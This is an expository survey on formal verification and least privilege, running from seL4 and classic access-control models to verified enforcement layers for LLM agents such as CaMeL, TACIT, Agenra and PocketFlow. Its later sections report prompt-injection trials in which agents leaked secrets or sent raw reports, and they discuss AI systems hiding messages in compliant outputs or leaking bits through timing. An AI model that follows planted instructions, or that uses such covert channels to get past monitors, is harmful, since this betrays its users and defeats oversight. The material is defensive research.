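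Murray and van Oorschot explain why even a perfect record of proof would not settle whether a system is secure. A proof is a deduction about a formal model, but only observations can support a claim about a deployed system. A new attack can therefore refute the claim even though the proof remains valid. They distinguish three meanings of "secure": that a system withstands the attacks people make on it over some period, that it withstands all possible attacks, or that it withstands any attacker with specified powers. Formal proofs suit the third meaning, but non-experts usually understand the word in the second sense. In February 2018, Google listed over 8,300 pages that mentioned seL4 alongside terms such as "unhackable" or "bug free".

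Murray and van Oorschot also point out that a theorem may not cover the system someone wants to run. seL4's information-flow theorem assumes that device interrupts are off. An owner who needs interrupts, and cares only about keeping programs out of each other's memory, might expect a weaker version of the theorem to apply, but in 2018 nobody had proved one. Murray and van Oorschot still consider proofs valuable, because developers find flaws while constructing them and reviewers can then concentrate on the assumptions.

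### The dispute over guaranteed safe AI

Some AI researchers want proofs about what an AI system will do in the physical world. *Provably Safe Systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) argues for this and calls such systems the only path to controllable AGI, meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) sets out a framework with three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect its surroundings, a safety specification states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier checks each output against the specification before the output takes effect. The safety specification is an attempt to write down A, in the notation used above.

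In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark described how his group trained a neural network to add numbers, automatically extracted a Python program from it and proved that the program adds any numbers correctly. He called it a toy example. Validation also takes no effort here, since everyone agrees on what correct addition is.

Dickson (2024) argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that such guarantees will not extend to the AI threats that matter most, at least in the near term. He illustrates the limits of current practice with the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Its engineers used a verification tool to show that the landing software would not fail because of its own bugs, but this did not guarantee a successful landing. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and by one analysis software accounts for around 20% of the risk, so perfect software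 would still leave about 80% of it.

Dickson's main objection concerns the world model. He says that proving a DNA sequence harmless would require simulating years of its effects on a human body. In 2022 a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. The specification is also difficult to write. Even a genuine photograph can mislead people out of context, so it is hard to define misinformation, let alone prove that a chatbot's answer will never contribute to it.

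A commenter on Dickson's post objected that he had attacked a stronger proposal than the one actually made, because showing that a DNA synthesiser cannot make certain listed pathogens does not require simulating a body. This is a fair reply, and the narrower property resembles an access policy. However, someone still has to choose the list, and the synthesiser could make a dangerous sequence that the list omits without violating the proven property.

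The critics still see a place for formal verification. Hatfield-Dodds (2024), in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, says he likes it and favours a portfolio of approaches, but thinks many papers claim far too much for verification.

*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025), an essay by one of the framework's authors, answers both critics. It argues that a world model can be vague as long as it is never wrong. For example, a model that predicts only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees can support a guarantee. If observations depart from the model, a monitor can switch the system to a more cautious controller. The specification can also mark certain states as off limits without describing everything people value. The essay presents the approach as safety engineering for particular uses and does not claim that it would solve every problem with AI.

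The essay also considers an AI that hides a message in an output that meets the specification. It proposes a second proof that the output is the only correct answer. The AI could then convey at most one bit, by giving the answer or declining to. A commenter asked how much economically valuable work has answers that anyone could prove unique. Most tasks people give agents, such as drafting an email or repairing code, have many acceptable outputs.

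Hatfield-Dodds attended the workshop where the framework was drafted but was unconvinced. In a comment on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, he complained that advocates describe well-understood, closed settings when they argue that the approach is feasible, but cite the dangers of near-future AI in general when they argue that it is important. He asked for a demonstration project. The essay lists passenger aviation, railways and autonomous vehicles as areas where the approach is already useful or soon could be. Dickson had already noted that no autonomous vehicle comes with a guarantee that it won't crash.

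Both sides accept that proof works where people can describe the relevant part of the world precisely. The permissions of a software agent are a promising case, because repositories, files and tokens already have exact definitions inside a computer. Dickson's objection to modelling human bodies is therefore weak against a proof that an agent stays within its permissions. It is much stronger against a proof that those permissions are harmless, because that proof would have to cover what people do with the agent's output.

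### Is a short specification easier to judge?

Defenders of formal proof have a good answer to the objection that a specification may be wrong. People have to judge something in any case, and a proof lets them judge a document much shorter than the program. Gerwin Klein told programmers in 2009 that the seL4 proof removed the need to consider 7,500 lines of C. For the Secure Access Controller, a reviewer can study a small graph of labels instead of millions of lines of Linux. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* adds that people with different interests can inspect an explicit specification and object to it, though its author grants that what people specify may still differ from what they intend.

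A short theorem statement saves reading, but it can still be hard to understand. Benjamin Pierce, a leading researcher in the field, told Murray and van Oorschot that he needed about a week's work to understand seL4's main correctness theorem well enough to prepare two lectures on it. The assumptions behind a theorem may also be much longer than its statement. Murray and van Oorschot examined another team's proof about an Arm processor and found that its model treated some unpredictable behaviour unrealistically. They judged the discrepancy harmless for that proof, but to find it they had to study definitions that run to about 7,000 lines.

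An omission is harder to notice than a mistake because the reader has to think of something that isn't there. IronFleet's specification didn't cover repeated requests, and Fonseca and colleagues write that the gap was not obvious to them at first. The graph of labels has a similar weakness, because it depends on the map that assigns a label to each object being correct. A reviewer who reads only the graph won't see that someone has given a secret file a public label.

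The policy with a single label is the shortest possible, but it protects nothing. GitHub's one-word "repo" scope covers every repository the user can reach, and an owner who approves it has to work out much of what that includes. Software can help by listing what a policy allows before anyone agrees to it.

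## Which questions about a policy can a machine answer?

Listing what a policy allows is easy when nobody can change the rights in it, but harder when subjects can pass rights on, because the owner also needs to know which rights subjects could later obtain. For example, could an assistant ever obtain the right to read a particular database, given the rights everyone holds today? Security researchers call this the safety question.

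### Why no program can answer the safety question for every system

Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman (1976), in *Protection in Operating Systems*, proved that no algorithm can answer the question for every system. They describe a system's state as a table, the access matrix, with a row for each subject and a column for each object. Each cell lists the rights that the subject has over the object. Subjects change the table through commands. A command checks that certain rights are present and then carries out a fixed list of steps, which can enter or delete a right and create or destroy a subject or object. For example, this command lets a file's owner share it:

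if own is in (owner, file), then enter read into (friend, file).

A command leaks a right if it enters the right in a cell that did not contain it. A state is safe for a right if no sequence of commands from that state can leak the right. A leak can be harmless, since people share files on purpose. Harrison and colleagues therefore suggest removing trusted subjects from the table before checking whether a state is safe. Otherwise the answer is trivially "unsafe", because the owner could always give the right away.

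The proof shows that such commands can imitate any Turing machine, an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape. No algorithm can decide, for every Turing machine, whether it will ever reach its final state. Suppose the first four cells of the tape contain W, X, Y and Z, and the machine is in state q and reading the second cell. Four subjects, s₁ to s₄, represent the cells, and each owns the next, which records their order. Each subject has a right over itself, named after the symbol in its cell, and s₂ also has the right q over itself.

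Suppose the machine's rule for state q and symbol X is to write Y, move left and enter state p. The matching command checks that s₁ owns s₂ and that s₂ has q and X over itself. It then replaces X with Y, deletes q, and gives s₁ the right p over itself. When the machine moves past the last cell, another command creates a new subject. At most one command applies at any moment, so the table follows the machine step by step. The right named after the final state leaks exactly when the machine reaches that state. An algorithm that decided safety for every system would therefore decide whether any given Turing machine reaches its final state, which no algorithm can do.

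Tripunitara and Li (2006), in *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, found two errors in the 1976 paper, but neither affects this theorem. They also noted that the theorem concerns whether a right can leak anywhere, while an owner usually cares about a particular subject and object. Later papers had asserted that this narrower question is also undecidable, but Tripunitara and Li knew of no proof, so they supplied one.

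Despite this result, the question can be answered for some individual systems and some restricted classes of systems. It is decidable if every command has only one step, but such a system could not create a file and record its owner in the same command. It is also decidable if commands cannot create anything, although the computation probably takes exponential time in the worst case. Harrison and colleagues wrote that their theorem should not discourage people who verify operating systems, since they only have to work on restricted or individual cases. seL4's authority-confinement theorem covers one such individual case.

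### Passing rights in the take-grant model

The take-grant model fixes the commands in advance. Lipton and Snyder (1977), in *A linear time algorithm for deciding subject security*, showed that the safety question then has a fast answer. The model represents a system as a graph, in which an arrow from x to y carries the rights that x has over y. Snyder (1980), in *Theft and Conspiracy in the Take-Grant Protection Model*, gives four rules:

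- Take: if x has the take right over y, x can acquire any right that y has over something else.
- Grant: if x has the grant right over y, x can give y any right that x has over something else.
- Create: x can create a new node and have any rights over it.
- Remove: x can give up rights it has.

The following example adapts one of Snyder's. An assistant A has the grant right over a deployment agent D, and D may read a database B. The owner intends A to hand capabilities to D and to receive none back. There is no arrow from A to B, and A has no take right over D. Yet A can obtain the right to read B in four steps:

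1. A creates a folder N, with take and grant rights over it.
2. A gives D the grant right over N.
3. D gives N the right to read B.
4. A takes the right to read B from N.

The folder lets two cooperating subjects pass rights against the direction of the original arrow, so a take or grant arrow between them can carry rights both ways. An algorithm can therefore ignore the arrows' directions and look for groups of subjects connected by take or grant arrows. Within such a group, every subject can obtain any right that another member has. Paths through passive objects, such as files, must meet extra conditions because a file cannot start a transfer. The test takes time proportional to the size of the graph, even though subjects may create any number of new nodes.

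In the example, D has to cooperate by carrying out step 3. Snyder also defines theft, in which a subject obtains a right without any original holder granting it to anyone. A could steal D's right to read B only if A could get the take right over D. Nobody has that right and none of the rules can produce it, so theft is impossible here. But if D is a language-model agent, the owner should pay more attention to the test that assumes cooperation, because someone might use prompt injection to persuade D to carry out step 3.

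A might also learn what is in B without having the right to read B, for example if D copies records from B into a file that A reads. *Theft of Information in the Take-Grant Protection Model* (Bishop, 1988) uses separate rules to trace such flows. Bishop calls a system secure only if its model is safe and the system implements that model correctly.

Elkaduwe, Klein and Elphinstone (2008) worked on the first of these conditions in *Verified Protection Model of the seL4 Microkernel*. They wrote a take-grant model of seL4 and proved its properties in about 2,000 lines of Isabelle/HOL. seL4 has no take right, so capabilities spread only through grants, but the direction of granting can still be reversed. If A has the grant right over both D and itself, A can give D the grant right over A, and D can then send capabilities to A.

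Elkaduwe and colleagues proved, as their main theorem, that if no chain of grant arrows connects two existing programs, in either direction, neither will ever be able to pass authority to the other. They also proved that a whole group of connected programs, including any created later, never gains more combined authority over an existing object than the group had at the start. The program that sets up the system can therefore check the initial grants once. This check finds every transfer that could happen, though it may also warn of some that could not. The researchers only sketched how to connect this model to the kernel itself, and the later integrity proof used a fixed policy instead.

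### Comparing two versions of a policy

Organisations usually write policies as rules, because a table of every subject and object would be far too long. Rules can interact in ways their author did not expect. *Verification and Change-Impact Analysis of Access-Control Policies* (Fisler, Krishnamurthi and colleagues, 2005) presents Margrave, a tool for finding these interactions in policies written in XACML, a standard language for access rules. Margrave takes a policy and a property, and either confirms that the property holds or returns counterexamples.

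Their example is a university where faculty assign grades and students receive them. One property is that no student can assign an external grade, the kind for which faculty take final responsibility. The first version of the policy failed because XACML allows one request to contain several actions. A student could ask to receive a grade and assign one in the same request, and the rule permitting the first action also allowed the second. After the researchers excluded such requests, Margrave found another problem, which was that a person could be both a student and a faculty member.

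Margrave can also compare two versions of a policy and return the differences in what they allow. In one version, a careless author gave teaching assistants the same rights as faculty. The comparison showed eight changes that granted new access, four of them involving external grades. An attentive administrator would notice the mistake without writing down any property, since hiring teaching assistants should not affect external grades. Fisler and colleagues consider this useful because organisations rarely manage to state all their requirements. A later thesis, *Margrave*, describes a version of the tool that accepts questions about several interacting policies and returns every matching scenario.

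Checking a property took at most 10 milliseconds on a computer of the time, though the 2005 version handled only part of XACML. Someone also has to study the list of changes for the comparison to be useful. Eight changes are easy to read, but a large reorganisation could produce far more.

### Turning cloud policies into logic

Amazon Web Services (AWS) rents out computing and storage, and its customers control access through written policies. *Semantic-based Automated Reasoning for AWS Access Policies using SMT* (Backes, Bolignano and colleagues, 2018) describes Zelkova, a tool that translates these policies into logical formulas. SMT solvers then determine whether any request can make a formula true. The formulas can contain strings, dates and internet addresses, and the answer covers all possible requests, according to *Proving security at scale with automated reasoning* (All Things Distributed,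 2019).

A sample policy in Amazon Web Services' *Access Control Verification for Everyone* (2020) shows what this involves. It has one rule that lets a certain account read the files in a storage bucket. Another rule denies every request for those files that comes from outside a certain private network. A denial overrides a permission, so the policy allows a request if

account ∧ read ∧ bucket ∧ ¬(bucket ∧ ¬inside).

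Here "account" means that the request comes from the named account, and "inside" means that it comes from the private network. The formula simplifies to account ∧ read ∧ bucket ∧ inside. To check that nobody outside the network can read the files, a solver searches for a request that satisfies both this formula and ¬inside. No such request exists, so the property holds. If someone deleted the denial, the solver could return a counterexample, such as a request from the named account on a home connection.

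The same method can compare two policies. If P and Q are their formulas, a request satisfies P ∧ ¬Q when the first policy allows it and the second does not. If neither P ∧ ¬Q nor Q ∧ ¬P has a solution, the policies allow exactly the same requests, even if they are written differently. Backes and his co-authors note that the problem Zelkova solves is PSPACE-complete, so some policies could in principle take an impractically long time to analyse.

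Someone still has to decide what to check for. Many customers want to know whether their data is public, and AWS had to define "public" before Zelkova could check for it. *Projective Model Counting for IP Addresses in Access Control* (D'Antoni, 2024) describes the definition, under which a policy is public if it gives access to anyone beyond a small number of trusted parties that it names, such as particular accounts or networks. AWS wanted customers to be able to block public access with one click, so the definition could not require any information from them. Internet addresses caused difficulty because counting each one as a separate trusted party could make a policy look public.

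IAM Access Analyzer, another AWS service, takes a policy and returns a short set of statements about who has access to a resource, according to *Stratified Abstraction of Access Control Policies* (2020). The customer does not have to specify a property to check. Instead, the owner reads each statement and judges whether that access is intended. Recognising an unwanted grant in a list is usually easier than thinking of it in advance. The list is less useful for finding under-privilege, because it omits people and programs that need access and lack it. Amazon designed a later policy language, Cedar, with automated analysis of this kind in mind.

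### Revising an agent's policy

Agents' policies often limit how many times an action may happen, which makes revisions harder to judge. *Agenra* (Shivakumar, Priya and Gao, 2026) gives the example of an agent that may delete file A once and file B once. The system searches the agent's permissions in order. The first permission covers one deletion of B, and the second covers one deletion of A. A developer then widens the first permission to cover either file. If the agent deletes A first, it uses up the widened permission and can no longer make its legitimate deletion of B, but it can delete A a second time, which the original policy forbade.

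Agenra is a policy language with a checker written in Lean, a proof assistant. The checker takes an old and a new version of a policy and tries to certify that every sequence of calls the old one allowed will still work. Shivakumar and colleagues tested it on 51 revisions they had written themselves. It certified all 21 that preserved the agent's workflows and none of the 30 that did not. The guarantee assumes that calls happen one at a time and that tools return the same results under both policies.

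A certified revision can still be unsafe. In another example, an agent must email Alice the public part of a report once. Raising the limit to two emails preserves every workflow that worked before but also permits a second email. An early version of this policy required the email's content to be public but did not require it to come from the report, so the agent could have sent Alice unrelated public text without breaking any rule. Shivakumar and colleagues added the missing rule by hand and stress that the enforcement software cannot infer such requirements from what the user intended.

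Analyses of several agents together also depend on the judgement of the security policy's owner. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (Parisel, 2026) proposes a graph of which agents can influence one another, for example because one can write to a file that another reads. The graph includes only connections whose potential impact reaches a threshold. Data about the organisation can inform the threshold, but Parisel leaves the choice to the policy's owner.

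### Who supplies the property?

Software can describe what a policy allows, list what a revision adds, and test the policy against any precisely stated property, but it cannot supply the property itself. In the GitHub case, software could have listed the private repositories that the token covered, but it could not have identified that access as excessive without information about what the user wanted.

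A language model could suggest properties that the owner has not thought of. Given the university's policy, it might well propose that no student should assign grades. A solver could then test the policy against that property, and a counterexample would give the owner a specific case to consider. However, a successful test shows little if the same model wrote both the policy and the property, because both could contain the same misunderstanding of the task.

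Margrave's university example offers some indirect support for using models in this way, since it suggests that people can spot a bad rule from its consequences without first stating the requirement. But the researchers introduced the error themselves and knew what to look for. Agenra's results do not show how well a model would do, because the application supplies the rules and its developers did not address how to infer a user's intent automatically. Agenra records a fingerprint of the interpreted request, which lets an auditor check later which interpretation the system used but does not show that the interpretation was correct.

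## Can the same kind of guarantee be given for AI agents?

Researchers have begun to prove that an AI agent's actions stay within a stated policy whatever the agent attempts, as seL4's developers did for ordinary programs. The proofs apply to the software that carries out the agent's tool calls, not to the language model. They cover much smaller or simpler systems than seL4's proofs do and assume that more of the surrounding code works correctly.

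### Leaving the model out of the proof

A language model only requests actions, and other software carries them out. If that software refuses every request outside the policy, it doesn't matter why the model made the request. Similarly, with the Secure Access Controller, nobody has to inspect the router's copy of Linux to know which network it can reach.

The alternative is to rely on the model to refuse forbidden requests. Christodorescu and colleagues point out that a guard that denies 99% of them still lets 1% through, and attackers can search systematically for inputs that work. Nobody can currently prove that a language model will always apply a policy correctly.

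A proof about the software surrounding a model can hold without assuming that the model behaves well. In *Containment Verification*, Moon and Varshney (2026) represent the model as a procedure with no body. The verification tool is given only the type of value the procedure returns, which is one of the actions an agent can request, so the proof must hold for every such action. The result therefore applies equally to a hijacked model, a confused one and a more skilful successor. It covers only actions, and Moon and Varshney exclude truthfulness and deception because checking a rule about those would require interpreting what the model writes.

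### Separating the request from the data

CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, defends against prompt injection by keeping the user's request separate from the material the agent reads. One model, the planner, turns the request into a short program. A second model reads untrusted material. An interpreter runs the program and handles the values that pass between its steps.

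Suppose a user asks an agent to send a report to the address in Alice's latest email. The planner writes a program that finds the email, has the second model extract the address and sends the report there. Instructions hidden in the email cannot add a step, because the planner wrote the program before the email was read, but they could still lead the second model to extract the wrong address. The interpreter therefore tracks where each value came from and who may receive it, and checks both before sending the report.

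The user has to trust the interpreter and the policy. Christodorescu and colleagues note that CaMeL also needs tools whose operations have a clear meaning. Odersky and colleagues, who built a rival system, point out that CaMeL's programs cannot define their own functions, and that the interpreter loses track of a value's origin once the value enters a model's conversation as ordinary text.

Someone also has to write the rules for each application. Shivakumar and colleagues implemented a report-sending task using CaMeL's policy engine but not its planner or interpreter. They had to add code for the permitted recipient, the number of sends and the required approvals. With this code, the engine gave the right answer in all 416 test cases.

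### Checking the agent's code before it runs

Odersky and colleagues' system, TACIT, has the agent write its actions as code in the programming language Scala. The compiler checks the code and rejects anything unsafe before it runs. A capability is an ordinary value in the program, such as access to one directory, and the type of each function records which capabilities the function can use. A function that turns text into text without using any capability has the type

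String → String,

while one that also writes to a file f has the type

String →{f} String.

The program receives secret files in a sealed container. The agent can apply a function to the contents only if the function uses no capabilities, and the result goes into another sealed container. For example, the agent can count the words in a secret contract, but the compiler rejects a function that also copies the contract to f. If the agent prints the container, the user sees the contents on their own screen while the agent's model receives a placeholder. The secret therefore never enters the model's conversation, where CaMeL would lose track of it.

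An ordinary sandbox restricts the files and network addresses a program can reach, so it would not stop leaks made up of permitted steps, such as reading a private file and then contacting the model in the cloud.

The security argument relies on the Scala compiler, the library that supplies the capabilities, the software that runs the code and, if the owner uses one, a local model that may read secrets. Researchers have used computers to check proofs about the basic type system, but Odersky and colleagues say that the restricted form of Scala they give to agents needs a further proof. They also leave out timing. An agent could leak a bit of information by working longer on some secrets than on others. A person decides which folders are secret and which capabilities the agent starts with.

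The researchers tested TACIT on a software project containing passwords, a database and confidential documents. In 120 trials per model, the project contained planted instructions, and in 11 more the user asked for the secrets outright or posed as someone entitled to them. With the sealed containers, neither Claude Sonnet 4.6 nor MiniMax M2.5 revealed a secret in any of the 131 trials. Without them, Sonnet revealed secrets in 2 trials and MiniMax in 11. The containers did not reduce the share of ordinary tasks that either model completed.

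The researchers also ran TACIT on AgentDojo, a benchmark with four settings in which planted text is meant to divert agents from their tasks. The table compares their results with the scores CaMeL's developers reported for the same two models.

| Model | Setting | CaMeL: tasks completed | CaMeL: successful attacks | TACIT: tasks completed | TACIT: successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Banking | 52.8% | 0 of 144 | 56.9% | 0 of 144 |
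| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Office work | 53.8% | 0 of 574 | 50.5% | 0 of 574 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Slack | 48.6% | 0 of 105 | 40.0% | 0 of 105 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Travel | 1.4% | 0 of 140 | 64.3% | 0 of 140 |
| o4-mini-high | Banking | 62.5% | 1 of 144 | 59.0% | 0 of 144 |
| o4-mini-high | Office work | 81.4% | 0 of 574 | 52.9% | 0 of 574 |
| o4-mini-high | Slack | 68.6% | 0 of 105 | 47.6% | 0 of 105 |
| o4-mini-high | Travel | 74.3% | 0 of 140 | 68.6% | 1 of 140 |

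Both systems stopped almost every attack, but a system can also resist attacks by doing very little. CaMeL with Gemini 2.5 Pro completed almost none of the travel tasks. Odersky and colleagues call the two systems' completion rates comparable, but this overstates TACIT's performance in office work, where it trailed CaMeL by nearly 30 points with o4-mini-high. They give no scores for these models without a defence, so the table doesn't show how many failures the defences caused.

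They did measure how writing typed programs affected performance on two other benchmarks. In simulated customer service for an airline and a shop, three models scored 0.8 to 3.7 percentage points higher with TACIT than with ordinary tool calls. MiniMax's score for repairing real software faults fell slightly with TACIT, from 43.3% to 41.7%.

### A proof about the layer that carries out actions

Moon and Varshney's proof is about PocketFlow, a very small framework for building agents. A PocketFlow agent is a graph of steps, and the framework runs it in a loop, carrying out the current step and then moving to the next. Moon and Varshney verified a model of this loop in Dafny, a programming language whose tools check proofs about code, and compiled the verified code into Python.

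They write the policy as a condition Π(s, a, e, s′), where s is the state before a step, a is the action the model requests, e is the effect outside the system and s′ is the state afterwards. The policy in their demonstration allows the agent to read only files inside its workspace folder, call only tools on an approved list, and take only a limited number of steps. A refused request counts as a step with no outside effect.

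The argument has two parts and uses refinement, as seL4's does. Moon and Varshney first prove that a short abstract specification obeys the policy for every possible sequence of requests. They then prove that each step of the detailed system matches a step of the specification with the same request, and that the detailed step obeys the policy whenever the abstract one does. It follows by induction that for every sequence a₀, a₁, a₂, … and every step i,

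Π(sᵢ, aᵢ, eᵢ, sᵢ₊₁).

The theorem protects a real system only if every outside effect the agent can cause passes through the verified loop. If other code lets the agent open a network connection directly, the theorem doesn't cover that connection. Moon and Varshney therefore recommend running the framework inside a sandbox. They also have to trust Dafny, its compiler and the code that turns the model's text into a typed action.

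Language models wrote most of the specification and proof, starting from a template of properties. A model that can read the code may restate what the code already does as a requirement. To prevent this, Moon and Varshney hid the code from the model while it derived the properties. Automatic checks then deliberately damaged each proof and required verification to fail.

Moon and Varshney ran this process on two agents, both with the code hidden from the model and with it visible, and all four runs passed. Verification took at most 2.5 seconds for each path through an agent. But one of the passing specifications was partly empty. The second agent looks up documents before it answers, and the template had no field for the effects this involves. When the model was given the code, it left the template's nearest field blank. A rule about every item in a record is trivially true if nothing enters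 the record, so the proof succeeded although the rule restrained nothing. This is the same problem as the seL4 policy with a single label, on a smaller scale. Moon and Varshney found it themselves and propose a further check for it.

The demonstration has only four kinds of action. Moon and Varshney say that larger frameworks will need more proof cases, and they have not yet tested the method on an interface with dozens of actions.

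### Following data from one call to the next

Approving each tool and folder separately is not enough for many tasks. In the earlier example of emailing Alice the public part of a report, an agent with permission to email her could send her the whole report. The previous section described Agenra's checker for policy revisions. Agenra also checks each call as the agent runs, and the part that decides whether to allow the call is compiled from Lean code whose functions have proofs.

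Agenra gives each value a label with a sensitivity s, a set of categories C and a mark t that is true if the source is trusted. When a tool combines two values, the result gets the label

(s₁, C₁, t₁) ⊔ (s₂, C₂, t₂) = (max(s₁, s₂), C₁ ∪ C₂, t₁ ∧ t₂).

A text made from a public note and a confidential report is therefore confidential. In the example, only one designated tool, which removes the private fields, can produce a public version of the report. The recipient must match the address that a designated directory returned, so an email claiming that Alice has moved cannot change the recipient. Agenra deducts the send from the agent's allowance before the mail tool runs, and a failed attempt still counts.

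Shivakumar and colleagues prove that, for the kinds of tool their theorem supports, no public message contains confidential data unless that data went through a designated release tool. They assume that the labels are right, that the tools report everything they used and that the release tool removes the secrets. They also trust the Python code that translates policies and calls the tools. A false declaration is enough to defeat the check. In one test, the researchers registered a tool with fewer effects than it had, and Agenra allowed an undeclared deletion.

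The application's developers write the policy. In trials with live agents, Shivakumar and colleagues compared Agenra with a simple guard they had written by hand and with no guard. Without a guard, a Qwen model under attack sent the raw report in 15 of 20 runs, and a Hermes model did so in 1 of 20. Neither model sent it with either guard. However, the guards did not stop the attack from disrupting the delivery, which Qwen completed in only 5 of the 20 runs and Hermes in 10, with or without a guard.

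In these trials, Agenra used the early policy, which did not check where the public text came from, and it did no better than the handwritten guard. In a replay of calls recorded in the trials, that policy allowed five that the handwritten guard refused. A rule added later rejects all five. In separate trials with Claude models on GitHub tasks, no attack succeeded even without a guard, so those trials could not show any benefit from having one.

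### Wider systems with less proof

*Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026) describes a system that handles far more than PocketFlow does, including files, version control, child agents and tools the agent writes for itself. An operation needs a capability, must fall within the limits of the current task and must pass several other checks. Human approval cannot make up for a missing capability. Zhang's evidence comes from tests, which provide little information about requests that nobody tried. In the main evaluation, the system allowed no unauthorised effects and passed all 33 tasks.

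In *L3M*, Eisenach, George and colleagues (2026) present a system written in Lean at Amazon and prove properties of many of its individual checks. For example, they prove that a file tool cannot name a path that leads out of the agent's folders, and that an agent cannot create another agent with a larger grant than its own. They argue informally that the checks work together, and state that they have no safety theorem for a whole session. L3M also leaves the choice of grant to a person, and the software accepts a grant that gives an agent both private source code and access to any website.

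### One permission for many powers

A shell is a program that runs typed commands, which can read files, delete them or start other programs. Permission to run any command, unlike permission to delete one named file, specifies neither an operation nor an object. If the policy P includes such a permission, it allows everything that commands can do on that machine. The proof that the agent stays within P remains valid but guarantees very little. Moon and Varshney draw this conclusion about their own method and advise designers to give agents a narrow set of actions instead.

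Designers can limit an agent's shell, but doing so has drawbacks. TACIT lets an agent run only commands on an approved list. However, an external program runs outside the checked Scala code, so once one starts, the protection depends on what the list allows. In L3M, the ordinary shell runs in a sandbox with no network access. A person can also grant an unrestricted shell, but Eisenach and colleagues say that their confinement argument then no longer applies. Odersky and colleagues suspect that TACIT scored slightly lower on software repairs because programmers depend heavily on shells, which TACIT restricts.

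Browser agents have a similar problem because they act through clicks and keystrokes. A click might open a page or confirm a payment, so an owner can learn little from a policy about clicks. Christodorescu and colleagues describe ceLLMate, a system that checks the messages a browser sends to a website, which show more clearly what each action does. Its policies rely on information from the website's developers.

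### Text that others act on

An agent's authority also includes what people do after reading its output, and no list of tools records this. Eisenach and colleagues acknowledge this gap in L3M, whose controls don't apply to what the model writes to a person or anything the person copies from it.

The one AgentDojo attack that succeeded against TACIT was of this kind. A user asked for a booking at one hotel, and planted text in that hotel's reviews recommended another. The agent booked the right hotel but quoted the reviews, including the recommendation. The benchmark counted this as a successful attack because the other hotel's name appeared in the answer. Odersky and colleagues reply that the policy allowed public reviews to reach the user. They are right that the type system did not fail, and the harm was slight, but the same permission would let more misleading text through.

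Software can control some messages between agents. In Agent libOS, a message keeps the labels of the data it contains, and only an agent allowed to hold that data can receive it. This limits the spread of secrets, but Zhang does not claim that it stops a message from changing the receiving agent's plans. L3M has a stricter rule for files of build commands. An agent may edit such a file, but L3M will run it only after a person has approved its exact contents, and any later edit cancels the approval. This works because L3M itself runs the file, whereas an agent can read advice and follow it without passing a comparable check.

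### Credentials inside tool servers

A verified layer checks each request to a tool, but the tool may act with its own credential. Parkinson and colleagues note that an agent's credentials may come from its user or belong to an identity set up for the agent. In both cases, the issuer fixes what the credential allows when issuing it, and the agent's planning component cannot see those limits.

Suppose a layer allows only requests to list the issues in one repository, while the GitHub server behind it holds a token for every repository. Let L be what the layer permits and T what the token permits. If the server does exactly what each request asks, the agent's actions on GitHub stay within

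L ∩ T.

If the server is faulty or does more than it declares, the token T is the only remaining limit on what it can do on GitHub. A narrow token therefore protects the owner even when an assumption behind the proof fails.

The server may have other powers. Zhang points out that some tool servers run as ordinary programs under the user's account, so they can do things that Agent libOS never detects. In L3M, Amazon's cloud service determines what a cloud credential allows. Eisenach and colleagues warn that their checks do not replace choosing which credentials a session receives.

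### Is a language model every program at once?

Least privilege means giving a program only the permissions it needs, which requires knowing what the program is. Christodorescu and colleagues observe that an agent has no fixed program to analyse, because in effect it writes many programs as it works. A stronger version of this argument is that a language model amounts to every program at once, so no single minimal set of permissions exists for it.

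The argument holds for a fixed grant to a general-purpose agent. If N(t) is the set of permissions that task t needs, a grant that never changes must contain N(t) for every task the agent might receive. For a general assistant, that is nearly everything the user can do, and most of it is unnecessary for any one task. Parkinson and colleagues make the same point about a single permission set that has to serve all supported tasks.

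However, Saltzer and Schroeder defined least privilege in terms of the job being done. A shell can also run almost any program, but administrators give it the permissions of a particular account rather than full control of the machine. An agent can likewise receive N(t) for the task at hand, and an agent that only handles airline bookings has a fairly small set of tasks. The argument therefore rules out a minimal grant for the model in general, but not for each task.

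Even a single task may have no unique minimum set of permissions. An agent might be able to repair a broken build either by editing the code or by changing a setting, and neither permission includes the other. The agent may not know which it needs until it has investigated. Shivakumar and colleagues prove a small result about such uncertainty, which they credit to earlier work on digital licences. Suppose an agent has two permissions, each good for one use. The first covers A or B, and the second covers A or C. The agent does A first. If the system uses the first permission for this, the agent can no longer do B, and if it uses the second, the agent can no longer do C. With advance information about the next action, the system could choose the permission that keeps that action available, but no rule that must make a final choice from the calls so far can preserve both options.

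The argument does not weaken the proofs about enforcement, because Moon and Varshney already assume that the model may request any sequence of actions, which is the same as allowing it to be any program. Their theorem therefore does not depend on predicting the agent's behaviour, but whoever chooses the policy still needs an estimate of what the task will require.

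## How much authority is too much for a task?

An owner who has estimated what a task requires can compare the estimate with what the agent holds. The simplest comparison is a count. Write each permission as a pair of an operation and an object. Let N be the set of pairs the task needs and G the set the owner has granted. Then

over-privilege = |G \ N| / |G|,

under-privilege = |N \ G| / |N|.

Here |G| is the number of pairs in G, and G \ N contains the pairs in G that are not in N. Over-privilege is therefore the share of the grant that the task doesn't need, and under-privilege is the share of the task's needs that the grant lacks.

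Parkinson and colleagues give a worked example in which the GitHub assistant's user has access to 50 repositories, 48 of them private. If each of the assistant's 40 or so tools counts as a separate permission on each repository, the broad token grants 2,000 tool-repository pairs. Summarizing open issues needs only 2 of them. Over-privilege, the share of granted permissions the task doesn't need, is therefore 1,998/2,000, or 99.9%. Under-privilege is zero because the token grants both permissions the task needs.

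A read-only token for the one repository still allows the 24 tools that cannot write, so 22 of its 24 pairs are unnecessary, an over-privilege of 92%. By this measure, the token that would have prevented the attack looks almost as excessive as the one that allowed it. The number of unneeded pairs, which falls from 1,998 to 22, shows the difference better.

The measure of under-privilege can also mislead. Suppose the next task is to repair a broken build, which needs four pairs, and the read-only token lacks only the one for writing code. Under-privilege is 25%, but the agent can't finish the repair, just as it couldn't if it lacked all four.

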